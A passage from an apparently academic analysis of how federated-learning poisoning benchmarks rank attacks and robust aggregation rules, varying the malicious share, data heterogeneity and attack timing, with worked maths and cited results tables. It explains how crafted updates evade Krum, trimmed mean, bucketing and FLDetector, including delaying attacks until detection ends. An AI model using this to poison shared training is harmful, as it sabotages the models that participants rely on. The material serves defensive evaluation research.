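For ALIE, x equals z. Min-Max requires √(1 + x²) ≤ √2, so x is 1 whatever the share, and Min-Sum gives nearly the same value. Krum selects the crafted update as long as its score is lower than an honest client's:

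(n − 2m − 1)(1 + x²) < 2(n − m − 2)

With 50 clients, this gives the following distances from the honest mean, in multiples of r:

| Malicious clients | ALIE | Min-Max | Furthest update that Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 0.08 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 (20%) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 15 (30%) | 0.48 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 20 (40%) | 0.84 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 23 (46%) | 1.22 | 1 | 3.96 |

When 10% of clients are malicious, an attacker who tailors the update to Krum can move it only a tenth further than Min-Max can, and ALIE hardly moves it. At 40%, the tailored attack can move it more than twice as far as Min-Max, and ALIE can move it almost as far as Min-Max. A test at 10% would therefore make tailoring look almost pointless and ALIE look useless, while a test at 40% would make both look effective.

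The order at 20% agrees with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results for Krum on CIFAR-10, where ALIE did the least damage and the tailored attack the most. But distance alone can't explain these results, since Min-Sum did much more damage than Min-Max, although the two go about equally far in the simplified case. The direction of the update also matters, and clients with different data don't fit the assumption of equal distances.

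#### The mean and trimmed mean

ALIE moves the plain mean by (m/n)·z standard deviations in each coordinate. This shift is 0.008 standard deviations when 10% of clients are malicious and 0.34 when 40% are, a fortyfold increase. Min-Max's effect on the mean grows only about fourfold, in line with the number of attackers.

In a similar calculation for trimmed mean with normally distributed values, the Fang attack moves the result about 20 times as far as ALIE in one round when 5 of 50 clients are malicious. With 10 malicious clients it moves the result 5 times as far, and with 20 only 1.4 times as far. The attack with the larger shift per round doesn't necessarily do more damage by the end of training. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests with 20% malicious clients, ALIE lowered trimmed mean's accuracy by more than the Fang attack did.

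Inner product manipulation reverses the plain mean only if ε is greater than (n − m)/m, which is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. With ε fixed at 5, the attack at 20% makes the model worse at every step, but at 10% it only slows training.

### The share of all clients and the share in a round

In cross-device training, the number of malicious clients in a round can exceed a rule's limit even when the average doesn't. FEMNIST has 3,400 clients. If 680 of them (20%) are malicious and the server draws 60 per round, the probability of drawing exactly k malicious clients is

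P(k) = C(680, k) · C(2720, 60 − k) / C(3400, 60)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The average is 12, and Bulyan allows 14 with 60 clients, so the experiment seems to respect the limit. But 15 or more malicious clients take part in 20.5% of rounds, or about 100 rounds out of 500. To keep such rounds below 1%, the share of all clients would have to be no more than about 13%. Krum allows 28 malicious clients here, and the server would almost never draw more than that.

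The number of clients sampled per round strongly affects how often malicious clients exceed Bulyan's limit. If 20% of a large population is malicious, they exceed it in about 62% of rounds when the server draws 10 clients, but in only 0.4% when it draws 500.

Chen and colleagues object to tests that put a fixed number of attackers in every round, because the server chooses the clients at random. In their example, the server draws 10 of 100 clients, and they calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into the round. The exact figure is 69, since the server can't draw the same client twice in a round.

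Few attacks need to be that reliable, though. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, four or more take part in about 11% of rounds, which may be enough to do damage. Chen and colleagues also put the chance of attacking in five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but this is the chance for one particular client. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them is about 13%.

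In their own more practical tests, the server selects clients at random and 1–10% of clients are malicious. The published results cover only backdoor attacks, and a higher malicious share didn't always make these more successful. The clients also differed in data, devices and connections, so the results don't show how much of the change from idealised tests came from random selection. They also give no direct evidence of how random selection would change a ranking of untargeted attacks.

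A paper should state what share of all clients is malicious, how many clients the server draws per round, and whether the number of malicious clients in a round is fixed or random. If it is random, all attacks should run with the same sequence of draws. Otherwise one attack may look stronger only because the server happened to draw malicious clients more often when that attack was tested.

### When the server assumes the wrong number

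A server that draws clients at random can't know how many of them are malicious in a given round. In the FEMNIST example, it might set β in trimmed mean to 12, the average number of malicious clients per round. But about 42% of rounds would include more than 12. If 13 malicious clients send −1000 for some coordinate, the rule discards 12 of these values and averages the last one with 35 honest values, which moves the result by about −28. The attacker knows how many of its own clients the server has picked, so it can send extreme values only in rounds with more than 12.

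Multi-Krum has a similar weakness. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are malicious, but the server is configured for 5 and keeps 37 updates. Only 30 clients are honest, so at least 7 crafted updates enter the average, however extreme they are.

Krum is less sensitive to such mistakes. In the simplified case above, with 20 malicious clients, the furthest update that Krum selects lies at 2.29r if the server assumes the right number and 2.19r if it assumes 10. Overestimating the number helps the attacker slightly. With 10 malicious clients, the distance rises from 1.27r to 1.40r if the server assumes 20, because a crafted update then needs fewer honest neighbours.

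A wrong estimate of the number of attackers can therefore change the ranking of the attacks as well as that of the rules. If the server expects too few attackers, crude attacks with enormous values can beat carefully designed ones against trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but not against Krum. An experiment can test this by fixing the server's estimate, for example at 10 out of 50 clients, and varying the true number.

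### Evidence at realistic shares

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attacker who has to break into phones can realistically control at most 0.01% of clients, while one who only changes the training data on phones might reach 0.1%. Earlier work on untargeted attacks and defences mostly assumed 20–50%. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, these would cost over $6 billion, compared with $2.5 million for 0.01%.

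The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. An attacker with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. These estimates assume that the service keeps out fake accounts, so they don't apply to the fake clients that Mozaffari and colleagues consider.

#### Results for the plain mean

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and Purchase with 5,000. The server drew 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. They conclude that the plain mean is highly robust at realistic shares of malicious clients, contrary to the common belief that a single one can stop it from working.

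The reported figures for model poisoning on FEMNIST are inconsistent, however. With 0.01% of clients malicious, the introduction reports that accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4%, while the results section reports a loss of about 2 points. The introduction also reports losses of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 points on Purchase at the same share. It is unclear what these two figures represent, because 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 clients is less than one client.

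The accuracy measure also favours the mean. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of clients is about three, and only about 2 of the 500 rounds include any of them. In roughly one run in nine, none of them takes part. When the server picks one, that client can multiply its update by a very large number, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that this stops all further learning.

The reported accuracy comes from the best round of training, so it mostly shows how good the model became before the first successful attack. The final model could still be useless. Best-round accuracy is a fair measure if the server keeps earlier models and can identify the best one, but not if it deploys the last model.

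#### Results for robust rules

Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean each lost no more than 1 point at realistic shares of malicious clients, and less than 1 point in most settings even when the share was 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

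They define Multi-Krum and trimmed mean with the true number of malicious clients in each round, but using the exact number probably matters little at low shares. With 1% malicious clients and 50 clients per round, removing four values from each end would be enough in all but about one round in 7,000.

At these shares, it makes little sense to rank attacks against the three robust rules, because all the losses are close to zero and differences of less than a point could easily come from chance. The rules are also nearly tied, so it is reasonable to choose between them by how much computation they need, and norm clipping needs much less than Multi-Krum. With 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, however, norm clipping loses less accuracy than trimmed mean.

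#### The StackOverflow experiment

Khan and colleagues tested the plain mean on a much larger dataset of posts from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of its 342,477 users was a client, and the server drew 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds to train a language model. The Fang attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect when that share was low.

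The paper gives two different thresholds. It first reports that the mean was unaffected when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, but later reports that attack impact was 0% below 2%. The 2% figure is safer to quote because both statements support it.

This seems to contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found some damage even with only 0.01% malicious clients. Khan and colleagues note the difference and stress the value of testing on datasets made for federated learning, but the attacks probably differed too. With 2% malicious clients, about 64% of rounds would include at least one. If a single enormous update could stop learning, as it did in the earlier tests, the attack would almost certainly have had some effect.

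Khan and colleagues therefore probably used much smaller updates. Their server also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of recent updates, which may have limited the damage from any large updates. This attack failed at low shares, but an attacker free to choose the size of its updates might have succeeded.

### High shares when there are few clients

High shares are still relevant when organisations train a model together. If ten hospitals do so, a single compromised hospital is 10% of the clients, so an attack with a share of 0.01% is impossible. The rules' minimum numbers of clients also matter in groups this small, since Krum needs at least 5 clients to tolerate one attacker and Bulyan needs at least 7.

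Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems throughout training, or the organisation would have to break its contract. Their argument concerns how likely an attack is. If one happened, the share of malicious clients would be just as large, and a hospital network may want to know what a single compromised member could do. Khan and colleagues likewise say that small-scale experiments remain important, as long as researchers also test at large scale.

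### Plotting damage against the share

Testing with only one share of malicious clients can be misleading, as Khan and colleagues' results show. They tested their attack against FLDetector with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, FLDetector caught every malicious client at 5% and 10% but missed about a third of them at 15% and 20%. With FedAvg, it missed all of them at 5% and about two-thirds at the higher shares. If they had tested only FedSGD at 10%, FLDetector would have looked perfect at catching malicious clients, although it also removed 37% of the honest ones.

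A shared grid should plot attack impact against the malicious share for each attack and rule. With 50 clients, the points could be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 malicious clients. Bulyan's curve should stop at its limit of 11 malicious clients or continue as a dashed line with a note on the settings. For large networks, the points should run from 0.01% to 20% on a logarithmic scale, with enough clients at each point for the share to equal a whole number of clients.

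The experimenter should retune the attacks at each share of malicious clients and plot a separate curve for ALIE with its published formula. That curve would show how much of ALIE's weakness at low shares comes from the formula.

Plotting accuracy against the share of malicious clients lets the experimenter compare attacks without choosing a single share. For each attack and rule, the experimenter can report the smallest share at which the attack lowers accuracy by, say, 10 points. A smaller share means a stronger attack, since the attacker would need fewer devices. If the curves of two attacks cross, the experimenter should also report where, because the ranking reverses at that point.

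In the small grid described earlier, each additional share needs 174 runs for tuning and 145 for the final measurements. It also needs 10 new runs without an attack, because the settings of Krum and trimmed mean depend on the assumed number of attackers. Five additional shares take 1,645 runs, or about 17 days on eight graphics processors at two hours per run. An experimenter without that much computing time could plot full curves for the three or four strongest attacks and test the others at only two shares, one low and one high.

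## How differences between clients' data change the ranking

The simplified case in the last section assumed that all honest updates are the same distance from their mean. This is roughly true when clients hold IID data (drawn from the same distribution). When their data differ, honest updates are further apart, and a few may be much further from the mean than the rest. Both changes affect which attack does the most damage.

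### The spread of honest updates

An honest update is the sum of three parts:

uᵢ = g + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here g is the direction that all honest clients share, bᵢ is the shift due to client i's own data, and eᵢ is chance variation from the examples the client used in that round. Larger batches shrink eᵢ but not bᵢ. If bᵢ and eᵢ have typical lengths B and E and point in unrelated directions, an honest update lies at a distance r = √(B² + E²) from the mean.

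Min-Max, which limits the crafted update by the largest distance between honest updates, can then move the crafted update by r. Suppose g has length 1, E is 3, a fifth of the clients are malicious and the server uses the mean. With IID data, B is 0 and r is 3, so attackers who move directly against g shorten the server's step from 1 to 0.4. If differences between clients' data raise B to 4, r rises to 5 and the step shrinks to zero. With any larger B, the model moves backwards.

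Min-Sum and ALIE also send updates further from the honest mean as the spread of honest updates grows. Sign flipping doesn't, because it sends −λg on average whatever the spread, and neither does noise of a fixed size. More varied data should therefore favour attacks that scale with the spread.

Krum's score is a sum of squared distances. If every distance doubles, every score quadruples and their order stays the same, so an attacker can move twice as far and still have Krum select the crafted update. A few unusual clients have a different effect. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, 38 honest updates lie at distance r from the mean, and two lie at 3r. The two unusual updates are about 4.2r apart, which lets Min-Max place its update as far as 3r from the mean. Krum compares each update only with its 38 nearest neighbours, so the unusual clients barely change how far a crafted update can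 be from the mean and still be selected (1.28r instead of 1.27r). Min-Max therefore becomes three times as strong against mean aggregation, but Krum no longer selects its update.

### What robust rules lose without an attack

Robust rules can also discard useful information from honest clients. Suppose there are ten honest clients and no attackers, and only three have examples of a rare class. For some coordinate, these three send 1 and the other seven send 0. The mean is 0.3. Trimmed mean with β = 2 gives 0.17, and the median gives 0. Krum also gives 0 if the server allows for two attackers. A model trained with the median or Krum might never learn the rare class.

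The accuracies Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report without an attack fit this for the median. With IID data, the median was less accurate than trimmed mean by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, 3.0 on MNIST and 4.6 on Purchase. On FEMNIST, which is not IID, the gap was 9.6 points. Krum was less accurate than Multi-Krum by 17.3 points on FEMNIST but by 29.8 on Purchase, so differences between clients' data are not its only problem. Attack impact does not include these losses because they occur without an attack.

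### Two ways to split a dataset

Datasets such as CIFAR-10 don't come divided among clients, so experimenters have to split them. Fang and colleagues introduced one common method along with their attacks. It divides the clients into C groups, one for each class. An example of class i goes to group i with probability b, known as the bias, and to each other group with probability (1 − b)/(C − 1). The method then divides each group's examples at random among its clients. Khan and colleagues print the second probability as b/(C − 1), but with that formula the probabilities generally don't add up to one.

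With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 gives IID data. With a bias of 0.9, a client with 500 examples has about 450 from one class and five or six from each of the others.

The Dirichlet split draws the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, and a smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes them more uneven. In one version, the experimenter draws how each class is divided among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. In another, the experimenter draws each client's mix of classes and can give all clients the same number of examples. Papers may call either version "Dirichlet".

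Khan and colleagues compared the Fang and Dirichlet splits on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Under the Fang split, all clients had close to 500 examples, and they all had every class except when the bias was 0.9. Under the Dirichlet split, the amount of data and the number of classes varied widely between clients. The Fang split also produces clusters, because clients in the same group have nearly the same mix of classes, while a client under the Dirichlet split may have no close match.

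One way to put the two parameters on a common scale is to calculate the chance that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class. With ten classes, this is b² + (1 − b)²/9 for the Fang split and, on average, (α + 1)/(10α + 1) for the Dirichlet split:

| Split | Chance of the same class |
|---|---|
| IID | 10% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | 19% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% |
| Fang, b = 0.5 | 28% |
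| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 55% |
| Fang, b = 0.9 | 81% |

The term "non-IID" could apply to every row except the first, so two papers that both use "non-IID data" may have tested very different conditions.

### Trimmed mean on FashionMNIST

Khan and colleagues tested both splits on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with trimmed mean as the rule and 20 of 100 clients malicious. They ran a Fang-type attack, which they call Stat-Opt:

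| Split | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, b = 0.1 | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Fang, b = 0.9 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86 | 59 | 27 |

DYN-OPT, the stronger attack, reduced accuracy to 51% at α = 0.1, an attack impact of 35 points. The paper doesn't specify how clients computed their updates in these runs, but they probably used FedAvg, since it reports 87% accuracy on FashionMNIST with FedAvg and only 75% with FedSGD.

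The attack did three times as much damage under the Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 as under the Fang split at a bias of 0.9, although the Fang split concentrates each client's data more heavily in one class. Class concentration therefore can't explain the gap. Khan and colleagues attribute it to how similar the clients' updates are. Clients in the same Fang group send similar updates, while each Dirichlet client's update differs from nearly all the others, which makes a crafted update harder to distinguish.

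Differences in client size are another possible cause. Clients with little data tend to send noisier updates, which also adds to the spread, and client sizes varied only under the Dirichlet split. Repeating the test with a Dirichlet split that gives all clients the same amount of data would separate the two explanations.

Damage can also rise steeply under the Fang split. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr increased the split's bias from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST and Purchase, with Multi-Krum and the median. They report that every attack they tested did more damage as the bias increased, and that their own attacks outperformed ALIE and the Fang attack, especially at high bias.

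### The reversal in FLPoison's MNIST results

FLPoison includes both IID data and a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5. On MNIST with FedSGD, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy without an attack of 96.9% for IID data and 93.7% for non-IID data. Subtracting the accuracy under each attack gives these impacts, averaged over the defences:

| Attack | IID | Non-IID | Rank, IID | Rank, non-IID |
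|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 45.4 | 51.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Inner product manipulation | 29.6 | 51.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Fang | 29.3 | 47.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Min-Sum | 9.0 | 67.7 | 6 | 1 |
| ALIE | 8.2 | 62.1 | 7 | 3 |
| Mimic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8 | 8 |

The three attacks that scale with the spread of honest clients' updates (Min-Max, Min-Sum and ALIE) move from near the bottom of the ranking on IID data to the top on non-IID data. Among the seven attacks other than Mimic, the rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.71, so the order nearly reverses. An experimenter who tested only IID data would have dismissed the three attacks that do the most damage on non-IID data.

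Zhang and colleagues say that Gaussian noise and sign flipping work better on IID data because they affect similar clients uniformly. The figures support this for Gaussian noise but not for sign flipping, whose impact rose by 6 points on non-IID data. Sign flipping fell in the ranking only because other attacks gained much more. Another possible explanation for Gaussian noise is that its size is fixed, so it becomes smaller relative to the honest updates as they spread out.

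Min-Sum and Gaussian noise followed the same pattern on MNIST with FedOpt, where clients train for several steps per round. Min-Sum's impact rose from 7.5 to 66.9 points, and that of Gaussian noise fell from 33.5 to 14.5. ALIE's impact fell instead, from 45.4 to 34.6, so the greater spread doesn't help it in every setting.

The reversal also didn't appear on CIFAR-10. With FedSGD, Min-Sum's impact rose only from 7.9 to 12.4 points, while that of Gaussian noise fell from 22.6 to 20.2 and stayed well ahead. The Fang attack rose from 21.4 to 33.9 and ranked first. One reason could be that chance variation between batches already accounts for most of the spread on CIFAR-10. For example, if E is 3 and B is 1, differences in data raise r only from 3 to 3.16. Measuring E and B during training would test this explanation.

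#### The ranking of the rules

The order of the rules also changed. These are average accuracies on MNIST with FedSGD under the eight attacks:

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6 | 61.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Mean | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 |

The median was 9.3 points ahead of norm clipping on IID data but 9.5 points behind it on non-IID data, where trimmed mean also fell below the plain mean. Norm clipping may have done better on non-IID data because it keeps part of every client's update. However, part of each rule's drop from IID to non-IID data may be unrelated to the attacks.

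FLTrust lost only 7.1 points. According to Zhang and colleagues, its server trains on data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which gives it a reliable reference even when the data are divided unevenly among them. A real server might not have such a representative sample.

### Naturally different clients

FEMNIST needs no artificial split, because each client has one person's handwriting. Clients differ in which characters they have and also in handwriting style, which neither the Fang nor the Dirichlet split reproduces. They have 227 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 89, or 39% of the mean. Dividing ten equally large classes among 100 clients, with a separate Dirichlet draw for each class, gives a standard deviation of about 44% of the mean at α = 0.5 and 95% at α = 0.1. So although Dirichlet splits resemble real data more than Fang splits do, a small α can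 exaggerate the differences in how many examples clients have.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested FEMNIST with 60 clients per round and 20% of clients malicious. These are the attack impacts for two rules, depending on whether the attacker sees the honest updates:

| Attack | Krum, seen | Krum, hidden | Multi-Krum, seen | Multi-Krum, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
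| Min-Max | 0.1 | 1.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Min-Sum | 9.8 | 8.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| Fang | 18.3 | 1.9 | 34.5 | 30.8 |
| Tailored | 30.0 | 2.9 | 78.8 | 57.1 |

Min-Max had almost no effect on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST differ so much from one another that the limits on Min-Max and Min-Sum allow crafted updates far from the honest ones. Krum easily discards those crafted updates. This matches the example with two unusual clients.

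Yet the same attack reduced Multi-Krum to 7.1% accuracy. This may be because Multi-Krum removes each honest update from the pool after selecting it, while the crafted updates still have one another as neighbours. If the number of neighbours counted shrinks with the pool, a crafted update needs 35 honest neighbours at the start but only three by the 33rd and last selection.

Hiding the honest updates from the attacker also changed the ranking. Against Multi-Krum, the tailored attack lost 21.7 points and fell behind Min-Max, which lost nothing. On IID CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the tailored attack lost only 1.5 points. An attacker who controls 12 writers' devices can't estimate precisely what 48 other writers will send, and an attack tuned to the edge of what the server accepts depends more on that estimate.

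Natural differences also make attackers harder to detect. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent clients, on data with small changes to the images or labels. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and none on FEMNIST. They attribute the failure on FEMNIST to the greater distance between honest updates, although FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten.

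### Mimic and bucketing

The Mimic attack depends on differences between clients, because copying one honest client gives that client's data too much weight. Suppose that, for one coordinate, five of nine honest clients send 1 and four send 0, so the median is 1. If two malicious clients copy a client that sends 0, there are six zeros and five ones, and the median becomes 0. Every value matches one from an honest client, so a filter for unusual values doesn't detect the attack. A server could detect exact duplicates, but the attackers could add a little noise to their copies to prevent this.

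In FLPoison's results for MNIST, Mimic's impact with FedSGD rose from 1.0 point on IID data to 2.5 on non-IID data, but with FedOpt it fell from 1.6 to 0.6. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, its impact was 7.2 points on IID data and 6.5 on non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues attribute Mimic's better results on CIFAR-10 to heterogeneity, but heterogeneity can't explain damage that is at least as large on IID data. A possible cause is that copying one client many times also magnifies the chance variation in that client's batch.

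These results may also understate the attack. Zhang and colleagues allow the attackers to copy any honest client, but copying a typical one does little harm. A fair test would let the attackers choose which client to copy, within the same tuning budget as the other attacks.

Bucketing, a defence that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, is meant to make honest updates more alike before a robust rule is applied. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. In the example with a rare class, three clients send 1 and seven send 0. With random buckets of two, the three clients that send 1 are in different buckets two-thirds of the time. The median of the five bucket averages is then 0.5, and otherwise it is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.3, while the median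 without bucketing is always 0.

However, one malicious client contaminates the average of its whole bucket. With 10 malicious clients out of 50 and buckets of two, up to 10 of the 25 averages contain a crafted update, which can double the malicious share from 20% to 40%. Krum tolerates up to 11 malicious inputs out of 25, so this is still within its limit. With buckets of three, more than half of the averages could be contaminated (up to 10 of 17).

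Bucketing did worst of all the defences in FLPoison on MNIST with FedSGD, averaging 52.1% accuracy on IID data and 26.4% on non-IID data. But Zhang and colleagues state that bucketing with Krum needs 2m + 2 < n/s, where m is the number of malicious clients, n the total number of clients and s the bucket size. If 24 of 50 clients were malicious, as seems to be the case, no bucket size meets this condition. With 4 of 20 malicious under FedOpt, only a bucket size of one meets it, which is the same as not bucketing. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well bucketing handles differences between clients' data when the malicious share is within this limit.

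### Differences in devices and connections

Chen and colleagues argue that experiments should combine differences in data with differences in devices and connections, which they call hybrid heterogeneity. They also note that data can differ in labels, features, quality and quantity. Hospitals can differ in all four ways, since a large hospital may have more patients, different diseases and fewer misdiagnoses than a small one. Their simulation mainly varies the labels, using a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.9 in the "practical" setting. With ten classes, this is a mild difference by the measure in the table of splits.

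Slow devices train for fewer passes and so tend to send shorter updates. This adds to the spread of updates even when all clients have similar data, and could help attacks such as Min-Max. Missed deadlines also change the share of updates that are malicious. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and 12 of the 40 honest ones miss the deadline, the malicious share of the updates received rises from 20% to 26%. Bulyan, which needs 43 updates to tolerate 10 attackers, then has only 38.

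Hybrid heterogeneity could help attacks that exploit the spread among honest updates. It could also help simple attacks such as sign flipping, because attackers who wait for honest updates may miss the deadline. The backdoor results of Chen and colleagues don't show which effect is larger. An experimenter could find out by keeping the data split fixed and adding slow devices and missed deadlines one at a time.

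### Which splits to report

A comparison should include IID data, Dirichlet splits with α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and one naturally divided dataset such as FEMNIST. IID results give a cautious estimate of the damage most attacks do, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used mainly IID data because they considered it the hardest to poison. The two Dirichlet splits show whether the ranking changes as clients' data differ more. The Fang split is worth adding to reproduce older results.

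For each split, the paper should state the exact procedure, the parameter, and how many examples and classes the clients have. Each repeat should use a different division of the data, because a single draw at α = 0.1 can be unusual. To show whether two datasets with the same α give attackers similar conditions, the experimenter should also record the spread of the honest updates relative to the length of their mean at several points in training.

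Overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class or to clients with unusual data. Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the defence papers they surveyed evaluated clients individually, and they recommend reporting accuracy per client and per class. In the rare-class example, the median could fail completely on that class and still have high overall accuracy if few test examples belong to it.

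## How the timing of an attack changes the ranking

In most of the tests described so far, the malicious clients appear to have attacked in every round. A real attacker might gain control of the clients only halfway through training, stop early, or pause to avoid detection. "Timing" can refer to the round in which an attack starts, how many rounds it lasts, whether the malicious clients attack in every round, or whether they coordinate their updates across rounds. Changing one of these often changes another. For example, an attack that starts halfway through training lasts only half as long.

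### The starting round

The round in which an attack starts matters most for rules that use past rounds. Centered clipping uses the previous round's result as a reference and limits how far each update can move the new result from it. Suppose the server clips once per round, the reference starts at zero, and all honest clients send the same update of length 4τ, while a fifth of the clients are malicious and pull in the opposite direction. The reference then takes five rounds to come within τ of the honest update, compared with three without an attack. If the attack starts only after the reference has reached the honest update, the same attackers can move it at most τ/4 away. Centered clipping therefore benefits from a later attack, though in this example the benefit lasts only a few rounds.

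Against other rules, an attacker benefits from behaving honestly at first. As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it, adaptive federated averaging lowers a client's weight when it discards the client's update, and otherwise keeps or raises the weight. Malicious clients that delay their attack can therefore begin it with more weight than if they had attacked from the first round.

FLDetector provides a clearer example. Xie and colleagues ran it for 300 rounds, removed any clients it flagged, and then retrained the model from scratch with the median and no further detection. Malicious clients that behaved honestly for those 300 rounds would have faced only the median afterwards. The paper also reports results for the median alone, so we can estimate what waiting would have done on CIFAR-10:

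| Attack | Error rate, attacking during detection (%) | Error rate, median alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.47 | 34.47 |
| Fang | 34.47 | 52.01 |
| MPAF | 34.47 | 61.04 |
| Min-Max | 90.01 | 54.55 |
| Min-Sum | 90.02 | 46.00 |
| PoisonedFL | 90.00 | 90.01 |

Waiting until detection ended would have made the Fang attack and MPAF effective, but it would have made Min-Max and Min-Sum much weaker. Those two probably did so well during detection because FLDetector removed honest clients.

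The server's learning rate also affects late attacks. For CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used a learning rate of 0.5 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.05 for the last 200. Those last 200 rounds are a sixth of the training but contribute only 2% of the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. If the server averages the updates, an attacker who starts in round 1,001 can make up for the lower learning rate by sending updates ten times as large. Rules that reject or shorten large updates would prevent that.

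Waiting can also give an attacker information. In one test by Xie and colleagues, fake clients with no data of their own collected the global models from 40 clean rounds, used them to reconstruct training data, and then ran existing attacks with that data. On MNIST with median aggregation, the Fang attack left the error rate at 4.71%, the same as without an attack. When the attacker saw all honest updates instead, the error rate was 8.43%. The 40 rounds were less than 1% of the training, so the delay can't explain much of this difference. The reconstructed data was probably a poor substitute for the real updates.

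### Duration and training length

*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) says that untargeted attacks can take place in one round or over several. A single very large update can ruin a model if the server uses the mean. The median and norm clipping limit how far the model can shift in each round, so an attack on them needs several rounds.

Suppose the values that 40 honest clients send for one parameter have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts the server's result by 0.05 in the same direction every round. The average of the honest values varies by about 0.16 from round to round, so the shift is too small to see in a single round. After 10 rounds, the attack has moved the parameter by 0.5, about as much as random variation has. After 1,000 rounds, the attack has moved it by 50, while random variation has moved it by about 5.

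In practice, honest clients' updates counteract the attack when the model gets worse. If they undo 1% of the attack's accumulated shift each round, the shift reaches 3.2 after 100 rounds and eventually levels off at 5. If the attack stops after 100 rounds, another 100 clean rounds reduce the shift to 1.2. A short attack early in training may therefore have little effect on the final model.

#### 2,000 rounds or 50

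Khan and colleagues argue that slow training gives attackers more time. They cite an earlier study in which a Fang-type attack on MNIST lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, an attack impact of 15 points. When Khan and colleagues used FedAvg, they reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%, an impact of 2 points.

These figures are less precise than they look. Elsewhere, Khan and colleagues report a loss under FedAvg of less than 1 percentage point. When they repeated the FedSGD experiment themselves, the attack lowered accuracy by 12 points, from 92% to 80%. The gap between FedAvg and FedSGD is still large.

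Besides the number of rounds, the two experiments differ in their training settings, and FedAvg clients take many steps per round. With 100 clients and one pass over the data per round, each client would take about 900 steps in 50 rounds. Honest clients would still do a lot of training, while attackers would have 50 chances to interfere instead of 2,000. Extra local steps may also weaken the attack directly, as Fang and colleagues found. To isolate the effect of duration, an experimenter could keep FedAvg and its settings fixed and continue the attack for 2,000 rounds.

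Training length can also change which attack looks strongest. If Xie and colleagues had stopped their MNIST test of trimmed mean at round 1,000 instead of 6,000, the Fang attack would have looked very effective, because the model recovered only after round 1,000.

### Attacking in only some rounds

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers who change their behaviour during training. In each round, every malicious client decides independently whether to send a crafted update or an honest one. The paper's defence, also called EnCAgg, is designed for this situation and relies on the server knowing at least two particular clients to be honest. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most, groups updates that are close together in those directions, and keeps the group nearest to the known honest clients. A second grouping step recovers honest updates that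 the first one missed.

EnCAgg doesn't need to know how many clients are attacking, and it gives clients no credit for good behaviour in earlier rounds. These are the attack impacts on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, two of them malicious:

| Rule | ALIE | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Median | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| FLTrust | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Krum | 0.2 | 2.1 |
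| EnCAgg | 0.6 | 1.0 |

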